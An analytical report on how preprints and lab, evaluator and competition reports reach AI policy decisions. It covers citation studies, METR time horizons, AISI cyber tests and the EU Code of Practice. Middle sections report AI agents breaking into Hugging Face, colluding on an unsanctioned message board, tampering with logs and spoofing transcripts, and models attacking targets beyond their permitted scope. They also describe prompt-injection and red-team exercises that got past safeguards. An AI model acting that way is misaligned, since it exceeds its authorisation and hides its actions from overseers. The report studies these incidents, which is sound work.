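The researchers checked 180 papers by hand and found that they had recorded the publication status of 169 correctly (94%). If all the errors ran in the same direction, the true share of citations going to preprints would be about 36% or 48%, rather than 41.9%. The 41.9% figure also leaves out 913 of the 5,364 research citations in the table. The share would be 35% if none of those went to preprints and 52% if all of them did. It is therefore safer to describe the share as between a third and a half.

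#### Preprints and other grey literature

Preprints make up only 7% of the citations in these comments (1,867 of 26,540), because commenters cite websites far more often than research. The "other websites" category has five times as many citations as preprints. The researchers note that websites can hold anything from technical reports and company blog posts to articles for general readers, and they don't know how much of each they found.

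System cards, evaluator reports and forum posts probably fall mostly into that category. The researchers identified research articles by links to scholarly sites such as arXiv or by matches in a database of academic works. A technical report on a company's own site would usually fail both tests. If a company attached the report to its comment, the researchers removed it with the other attachments. The 41.9% is therefore little evidence of how often the comments cite grey literature other than preprints, which could be more common in them than preprints are.

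#### Who cites preprints

The raw share ranged from 26.4% among trade associations and coalitions to 51.0% among civil society organisations. No difference between groups was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for comment length and for organisations that commented several times, but the estimates are imprecise. For example, government bodies that commented had about half the odds that businesses had of citing a preprint instead of a reviewed article, but the 95% interval for this ratio (0.47, from 0.21 to 1.07) is consistent with either a large difference or none.

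*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites a study by Hemmerich, Klein and Berman of comments on US tobacco rules, which found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on unreviewed sources and on sources with conflicts of interest. The AI study did not record which side each comment took, so it can't show whether the same pattern holds in AI policy.

The researchers recorded when organisations cited their own work. Businesses cited their own research 117 times, and 75 of those citations (64.1%) were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities and 48.6% for civil society organisations. The 95% interval for businesses runs from 55% to 72%, but it treats the 117 citations as independent. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for more than half of self-citations of all kinds, so a few companies could have produced much of the business figure. The researchers present that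 figure as a subject for further study.

In the paper's data, 40.3% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses, although the paper's discussion says that business commenters "most often refer to their own research". Companies' citations of their own preprints make up only about 4% of all the preprint citations. Only about 800 of the 3,817 self-citations went to research articles, and most of the rest presumably went to the organisations' own websites.

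#### How many preprints later passed review

The 1,867 citations went to 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. This is well below the estimate that Zhou and colleagues cite for computer science preprints on arXiv, about 77%. They say the figure is low because many of the preprints were recent and could still be published.

That is probably part of the explanation, but some of these preprints may never pass review. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, found that a growing share of preprint citations in long-established journals across many fields went to papers that had not been formally published. Neither the growing supply of preprints, nor faster publishing, nor a handful of famous preprints explained the trend. If commenters on AI rules behave like journal authors, they may regard a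 preprint as a finished source.

### Research papers that mention AI and policy

The other 40% figure comes from a 2025 study by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* says the study shows that citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. An earlier version of the study, since withdrawn and replaced, suggests this description is wrong.

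In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the words "AI" and "policy", and counted how many of the papers cited at least one arXiv preprint. They state that they did not examine official policy documents. The table gives the percentage of papers that cited a preprint. The last column adds the three regions together, so it may count a paper twice if its authors work in two of them.

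| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 2017 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 0% | 6.8% |
| 2018 | 31.4% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 24.0% |
| 2020 | 28.5% | 22.0% | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| 2021 | 43.6% | 31.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% |
| 2023 | 50.4% | 40.9% | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| 2024 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 42.2% | 38.5% |

The combined figures for 2015 and 2024 are close to the later version's 5% and 40%, so the two versions probably use a similar measure.

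Papers on AI policy cite preprints more often than most research does. Miura and Sakata found that nearly one in five journal articles cited at least one preprint in 2021, the peak year. The combined figure for AI policy that year was 38%, even though Suh and colleagues counted only arXiv preprints and Miura and Sakata covered six servers.

Despite the overall rise, the combined share fell from 45% to 38% between 2023 and 2024, because the number of papers grew by 41% while the number citing a preprint grew by only 19%. One possible reason is that the public success of ChatGPT brought in authors from fields where preprints are less common.

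Suh and colleagues link the growth to the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They call the American increase in 2021 the largest in a single year, but their table shows a larger one in 2018, from 8% to 31%, before either event. Some percentages in their text also contradict their tables. For example, Europe's share in 2024 is 48.1% in the text but 38.4% in the table. The tables are more reliable, since their percentages match the counts beside them.

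#### Does "policy" mean policy?

A more serious problem is that the search may have picked up papers that have nothing to do with government. In reinforcement learning, a method that trains an AI system by rewarding good results, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. A paper on teaching a robot to walk could therefore easily contain both "AI" and "policy". Suh and colleagues describe filters for country and year but no step that would have removed such papers.

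Papers on reinforcement learning usually cite arXiv, so they would raise the share. Suppose that they made up a fifth of the 2024 papers and that 90% of them cited a preprint. For the overall share to be 38.5%, the share among the other papers would have to be

(0.385 − 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.8 ≈ 26%.

Nobody knows the real proportions, because finding them would require reading a sample of the papers. The sudden American increase in 2018 is consistent with a change in the kind of paper the search returned, since citation habits in an established field rarely change so much in one year.

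### Why the two figures can't be compared

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* says that its rate "tracks nearly identically" with that of Suh and Byrne. But its rate is the share of citations that go to preprints, while the earlier version of Suh and Byrne's study gives the share of papers that cite at least one. Suppose 100 papers have 50 references each, and 40 of the papers each cite one preprint while the rest cite none. Then 40% of the papers cite a preprint, but only 40 of the 5,000 references, or 0.8%, are preprints.

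If all reference lists are the same length, the share of references that are preprints cannot exceed the share of papers that cite at least one preprint. Preprints making up 41.9% of research citations therefore suggests much heavier use than 40% of papers citing at least one, and the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence.

The two measures also weight long reference lists differently. Suh and colleagues count a paper once whether it cites one preprint or thirty. The study of public comments counts every citation, so a university that submits a comment with 80 references affects the result as much as 20 companies that cite four articles each.

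### What official documents cite

Nobody appears to have published a count of preprints cited in official AI policy documents. Suh and colleagues mention that two US government documents, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) and the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), cite preprints and other openly available material, but they don't say how often.

Overton, which describes itself as the largest index of policy documents, is the obvious place to count preprints cited in AI policy. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the 17.5 million documents it held in June 2025 and found references to scholarly work in only 7.7% of them, though one document had 14,633. A count of official citations would have to exclude think tanks, which supplied 6% of the documents.

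A count based on Overton would probably also miss preprints, especially those that no reviewed venue has published. Overton identifies a reference by searching for it in Crossref, a registry of identifiers for scholarly works, but arXiv registers its identifiers with a different agency, DataCite. A search for an arXiv preprint may therefore find the published version, if there is one, or nothing.

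#### Indirect citation

Policy documents also cite one another, so research can reach an official document through an intermediate one. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, traced these routes for 9,963 AI-related policy documents, with over 1.6 million links to research articles. They call a link direct if the document cites the article itself, and indirect if it cites another policy document that cites the article. They also distinguish articles that reach a document by one route from those that reach it by several.

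Cao and colleagues conclude that indirect influence is more common than direct influence. In their summary, the two types of indirect link made up 44.95% and 48.83% of the total, or about 94% together, and the two types of direct link made up 3.41% and 2.81%.

The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each policy document that a document cites adds all of its own citations as indirect links. Suppose a document cites ten articles and five other policy documents, each of which cites 30 different articles. The document has 10 direct links and 150 indirect ones, so 94% of its links are indirect, even if nobody who wrote it looked at any of the 150 articles.

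Counting only direct citations misses preprints that policy documents rely on through other reports. Cao and colleagues found that intergovernmental organisations are important intermediaries. When a national ministry cites a report by one of these organisations, the ministry's reference list shows an official publication, although the claim may rest on an unreviewed preprint that the organisation cited.

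### The references in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a good example of an intermediate document. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit started the series to give policymakers a shared summary of the science. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

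The full list has 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing with the same title. References 62 to 154, which come from the chapter on how AI systems work and what they can do, break down as follows:

| Type, as the list gives it | References | Marked with an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprints | 48 | 17 |
| Preprints on other servers | 2 | 0 |
| Journal and conference papers | 25 | 0 |
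| Reports, web pages and news | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 93 | 25 |

Preprints make up 54% of these references, or two-thirds if only research papers count (50 of 75). The two-thirds figure is more comparable to the 41.9% for public comments. But these 93 references are a consecutive block covering about 6% of the list, and a random sample might give a different result. The chapter deals with recent technical work, where preprints are most common, and other sections, such as the one on labour markets, may rely more on journals.

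The list also overstates the share of unreviewed research, because it labels some published papers as preprints. *Generative Agents*, a study in which AI characters live in a simulated town, is one of the 48, but a peer-reviewed conference published it in 2023.

The other grey literature, 18 reports and web pages, makes up about a fifth of the block. Three of these come from the evaluator METR, two from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

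#### How the report marks industry sources

Bengio and colleagues mark industry references with an asterisk, both in the text and in the reference list, so readers can tell without looking up the source that a claim rests on a company's account. The report gives 12 examples of language systems and cites an industry source for 11 of them. The exception is Apertus, a model developed by Swiss public institutions.

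The asterisk apparently marks only industry work that has not passed peer review. In the block of 93, it appears only on preprints, reports and web pages. An OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, published at NeurIPS, has no asterisk, and neither do two medical studies by Google researchers published in *Nature*. The mark helps readers judge how closely outsiders have checked a source, but counting asterisks would understate the industry's role.

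#### Does the heavy use of preprints matter?

The report covers evidence published up to December 2025 and came out in February 2026. Limiting it to papers that had passed peer review would have excluded much of the latest work on a technology that changes within months.

The report's writers also chose which preprints to cite, and outside experts, the advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations commented on drafts before the report reached policymakers. Some of these readers probably knew the cited work well enough to spot a weak result. But they were reviewing a summary of over a thousand sources, so few of them are likely to have examined the data behind any particular preprint.

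Competition results also reach policymakers through this report. According to its executive summary, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Calculating such a percentage requires a known total, so it covers only threats the organisers already knew about, as in the contests on backdoors and deepfakes.

### What a citation does not prove

An author can cite a source without having read it, agreed with it or needed it. In *From evidence to impact*, Distel, Grimpe and Poetz examined how guidelines for treating diabetes use research. They found widespread use of both "token citations", where a guideline lists a study but gives it no credit in the text, and "hidden citations", where the text credits research without formally citing it.

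Token citations inflate a count of preprints by adding papers that contributed little. Hidden citations lower the count, and they may be especially common for grey literature such as system cards.

People can also choose sources to support a position they already hold. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites research by Furnas, LaPira and Wang on US congressional committees and think tanks. Those aligned with different parties cited largely different scientific papers, and only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. A preprint that appears in many comments may therefore be popular with one side without being well supported. The researchers who studied AI comments did not examine the context of each citation, so they counted a preprint the same way whether a commenter relied on it or criticised it. Their count also does not show whether the cited evidence changed a rule.

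#### References to papers that do not exist

A cited source may not exist. Language models sometimes invent references with realistic titles and the names of real researchers, and false references have reached official documents. In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health that cited several studies that do not exist, and issued a corrected version after the news site NOTUS reported the problem.

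The methods behind the citation counts are poorly suited to finding invented references. In the Overton study, Murat and colleagues counted a reference only if Overton had found an identifier for it and at least one of four academic databases listed that identifier. An invented paper has no identifier, so the count would leave it out. The policy document would appear to cite less research, and the data would not show that some of its evidence was false. Automatic matching can also link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, and the count would then include a study that the document never cited.

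Anyone can open an unreviewed preprint and examine its methods, which is impossible with an invented reference. Finding invented references means searching by hand for every reference that the software failed to match. Many will turn out to be real reports, web pages or books that the databases don't cover.

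## How laboratory, evaluator and competition reports reach official decisions

A reference list shows which sources officials named, but not which ones changed a decision. Individual cases can reveal more about a source's influence, because they show who produced the evidence, who checked it and what officials did next. Even then, it is hard to prove that a report caused a decision, since officials rarely say what they would have done without it.

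### Competition data in government hands

The American and British AI institutes, CAISI and AISI, helped analyze Gray Swan's 2026 contest on indirect prompt injection and received all the successful attacks.

CAISI says it helped develop the method of analysis and would use the data to advise on the design of future contests and improve its own security tests. In earlier tests, it had found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. Adding attacks that people had recently used against 13 models would make such tests harder to pass.

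These are plans, so they don't show what either institute has since done with the attacks. CAISI does not name any rule, purchase or warning that depended on the data. It says only that comparing models can help users understand the risks of the ones they might adopt. If the contest does affect a decision, it will probably be through a later government test, whose readers may not know that some of the attacks came from a competition. In such a test, the institutes can rerun the attacks and judge the results themselves, whereas citing the contest's published rates would mean trusting Gray Swan's scoring.

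### The unpublished exercise of 2024

An earlier American exercise shows that a government can help to produce evidence and then leave it unpublished. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe the exercise from the organisers' side. It had two stages:

1. In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence and NIST ran an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled attacked three language models in everyday scenarios. For example, they tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food.
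2. The organisers drew a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers. On 24–26 October, at a security conference called CAMLIS, this team attacked office software and other AI products that four companies had volunteered.

The second stage also tested a government guide to the risks of generative AI, published by NIST. The attackers had to judge whether its risk categories were useful for planning attacks, so NIST could have used the results to learn whether its guidance worked in practice.

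The report on the second stage never came out. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises an August 2025 WIRED account, which says that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards in two days and that the results stayed private, reportedly for political reasons. A participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team wrote a report and that it "was never published". The participant notes that this was in January 2025, when the US administration changed, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

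The evidence that the report went unpublished is therefore good, but the evidence for why is weaker, because the participant only hints at the reason. Kennedy and colleagues don't discuss the matter. Their short paper gives no results for the second stage, which The Decoder identifies as part of a NIST programme, and doesn't name the government partner. Outsiders have the figure of 139, but they can't tell how serious the weaknesses were, how many attempts it took to find them, or whether the four companies fixed them.

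In late 2024, Humane Intelligence ran a similar contest with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority to find cultural and linguistic bias in AI models across nine countries. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced useful data for new benchmarks and identified areas for further work, which Singapore's government is pursuing. This is the organisers' own assessment, and one co-author works for the Singaporean agency. Still, Humane Intelligence used broadly the same method for both contests in the same year, so the difference in what happened afterwards probably had more to do with the two governments than with the quality of the evidence.

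### METR's time horizons

METR publishes its best-known measurements on its own website, and they have reached policymakers although no government helped produce them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. The researchers timed experts on a set of software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models.

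The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart of these time horizons as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that publications covering AI, including Transformer, regularly cite the chart. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

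Outsiders can check much of this because the update covers publicly available models and METR has released enough data to redo the statistics. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian dropped this assumption and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

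A second reanalysis appeared nine days after METR's November update. METR takes the average time of the people who completed a task and treats it as exact, even if only a few people tried or METR had to estimate the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested what happens when that changes:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
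| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Take account of people who tried and failed | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more reliable than any single model's horizon. A 2.3-fold error equals about 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

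ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias because METR has not released the necessary data, which ErnestScribbler has requested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which could also change the doubling time.

METR staff have warned against taking single horizon estimates literally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At that point METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. The November update added longer tasks.

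It also added tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. An official who wants to know how fast AI is improving at software tasks with checkable answers can rely quite heavily on the trend. The trend is weaker evidence about when AI could run a research programme or do the many other jobs that people sometimes take the chart to predict.

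### Investigations that depend on a company's permission

Outsiders cannot redo the statistics when the evidence is held inside a company. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In OpenAI's case, many AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

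#### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the break-in, according to METR's opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR did the work without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

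The investigators concentrated on one week in July. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used an unsanctioned message board, and that some had tried to tamper with logs. noze adds that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Investigators in this position have to establish which records are genuine before drawing conclusions from them, and six days is a short time to do that.

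METR worked unpaid, which removes one reason to please OpenAI, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to investigate the next incident. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents. The commenter suggested that legislation should require this for sufficiently serious incidents. METR has also asked for more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

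#### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens with a statement that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

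Newsroom America summarises the finding as a possible doubling of the speed of progress. An outside reader can't retrace METR's reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report's weight therefore depends on how far the reader trusts METR's judgement, which makes it closer to an expert witness's opinion than to a scientific paper. Officials can at least see from the redaction statement how much they are taking on trust, which they usually can't from a system card.

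Evaluators also rely on what companies tell them. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions for its tests of GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR might not have been able to tell if an answer was wrong.

#### Anthropic's report on itself, and a government test

Anthropic published an assessment of its own models' security incidents in September 2026. As the developer, it had the most complete access. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The finding of recklessness is more credible because it reflects badly on the company. The finding of no concealment is reassuring, but outsiders have to trust that Anthropic searched its records thoroughly.

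AISI, a government body, has used such reports as background to a new test. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites four accounts of recent incidents: the institute's own incident report, a report by Anthropic that predates the September assessment, a report by OpenAI, and a news story about Meta. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran the model through simulated security tests to see whether it would attack targets outside the permitted scope. The model attacked such targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

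Here unreviewed reports helped determine what a government tested, and the government then collected its own evidence. If the companies had described their incidents inaccurately, AISI would have wasted some testing time, but its findings about GPT-6 Astra would not have depended on the mistake. The findings are limited because every scenario was a simulation and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks. The test therefore measured what the model attempts, not what it would achieve in public use.

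### From a test result to official advice in one day

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, is the institute's hardest test of this kind. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government body that advises on cyber defence, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

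Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The NCSC could respond so quickly partly because it already knew the test. AISI had spent five months building the network with SpecterOps, a security company, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. NCSC officials therefore understood the evidence much better than someone reading a system card. But because the NCSC reviewed the design, its endorsement is not an independent check. To repeat the test, an outsider would need the network and a version of the model with its safeguards off.

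AISI disclosed several conditions that made the attack easier. The models had no safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. If all three models had the extra access, the comparison between them still holds, but the result is weaker evidence that a model could break in from an ordinary starting point. Peer reviewers would have had little chance of finding such an error from a manuscript unless AISI told them about it.

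The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on this network is about 74% to 100%. But they all used the same network, so they provide only one example of how the model performs against well-defended companies.

AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. When OpenAI launched the model later that month, it rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI said its results supported the rating. AISI published its report after the model was already on sale with safeguards, so the public report could influence how companies defended themselves but not whether OpenAI released the model.

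Evidence from outside the laboratory was less alarming at the time of the NCSC's previous warning about AI. In September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing updates at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That doesn't contradict the test, since a capability can exist for some time before criminals use it widely. The NCSC's advice to expose fewer systems to the internet was sensible even if the test exaggerated the danger, because it also protects against human attackers. Its advice to install updates within hours is riskier, because a hasty update can break the system it is supposed to protect.

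### What the EU Code of Practice accepts as evidence

British officials chose to act on a report, whereas the European Union requires companies to produce such reports. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lists the four risks the Code concentrates on: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI systems. The paper notes that the Act itself does not specify which technical tests would provide meaningful evidence about such risks.

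The Code fills some of this gap with rules about process. A company that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the Code covers. The company's tests should be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and qualified outside evaluators should normally also test the model. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looks for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The Code does not require peer review. It treats grey literature as the normal form of evidence and relies on outside evaluators and the AI Office to check it.

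Companies still make many of the choices that determine how safe a model looks. Emmerson and colleagues grouped 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and tested 18 models on them, rephrasing the questions in four ways and also placing each one in a simulated workplace. When they counted only a model's worst answer to each question instead of its average, scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

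Some of that fall comes from the counting rule, which lowers every model's score, as it did in the contests on image defences. Human reviewers also found that 17% of the sampled rewrites no longer tested the same harm. Neither score is wrong, but a company that reported only the average would give the AI Office a much more reassuring result than one that reported the worst case.

### Evidence that regulators cite but don't act on

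In the United States, companies and researchers often submit such evidence to regulators in public comments. The share of preprints in those comments shows what commenters supplied, but the agencies may not have used it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarises a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In that study, about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the rule's binding text.

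Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy. An agency is harder to sue for ignoring an objection if it has considered that objection in writing.

Some of the evidence in the two-thirds may still have had an effect, because a comment that supports an agency's proposal can help it survive without giving the agency a reason to change the text. The remaining third may include comments that had no effect, since an agency may change a rule for its own reasons and cite a comment that happens to agree. Love also counted citations, so a rule that discusses hundreds of comments weighs more than one that discusses three. The study covered federal rules in general rather than rules about AI.

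Other research summarised in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* finds that comments have more influence. Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. In a survey by Topazian and colleagues, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. This is compatible with Love's result if data matters in a minority of cases, or if it mainly affects how officials justify a rule.

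### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Almost everyone agrees that AI policy should rest on evidence, but people disagree about how good the evidence must be before a government acts. In a 2021 memorandum, the Biden administration told US federal agencies to use the "best available science and data". In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew that memorandum and ordered agencies to rely on "gold standard" science, which must be reproducible and transparent.

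Whether an official can use grey literature depends heavily on the standard of evidence applied. An official looking for the best available evidence could use METR's redacted report on Anthropic, since nobody outside the company has anything better. An official who insisted on reproducibility and transparency would have to reject it, and probably the Zero Energy result too. Neither standard is equivalent to peer review. A preprint with open code and data could meet the stricter standard, which many peer-reviewed conference papers would fail.

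The main argument against waiting is that AI changes faster than researchers can publish. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in the three months that even a fast conference takes, and tenfold in a year. A reviewed study of last year's best model may then accurately describe a system that no longer matters. Some harms also leave no evidence until they have happened. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

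The argument for waiting is that unchecked claims are often wrong, and a rule based on a mistake can stay in force after the mistake is found. In earlier retests, the winning image defence of 2017 failed within months, and most of the Inverse Scaling Prize's trends weakened or reversed on a larger model. A law based on either result would have relied on a finding that no longer held.

Both sides also worry that companies will use evidence to control regulation, but they draw opposite conclusions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes research comparing AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. On this view, companies control the data and computing power needed to study their products, so a government that demands conclusive proof lets them decide when it can act. The same paper cites Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer regulators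 towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. A government that acts quickly on company reports would be easier to steer in this way.

The paper's data give little support to the idea that public comments alone produce this kind of control, because businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters. But the comments would not show any influence through system cards, private briefings or decisions about which evaluators get access.

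Part of the dispute disappears once the cost of a particular action is clear. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a report is right. It is worth taking when the probability that the report is right exceeds

C / L.

A 5% chance of the loss is enough to justify acting if the loss would be 20 times the cost of acting, but officials should be at least 80% sure if it would be only 1.25 times the cost. Telling companies to take unnecessary systems off the internet is close to the first case, and banning a widely used model may be close to the second. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which is worth more when a decision is hard to reverse and when someone is going to collect that evidence.

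Governments can also take measures that produce the missing evidence. AISI did this by testing a new model in response to the companies' incident reports, and the EU does it by asking for outside evaluation. These measures do relatively little harm if the original report was wrong. They work only if the government can get access to the model and is willing to publish what it finds. The participants in the 2024 exercise had access but were not willing to publish their findings.
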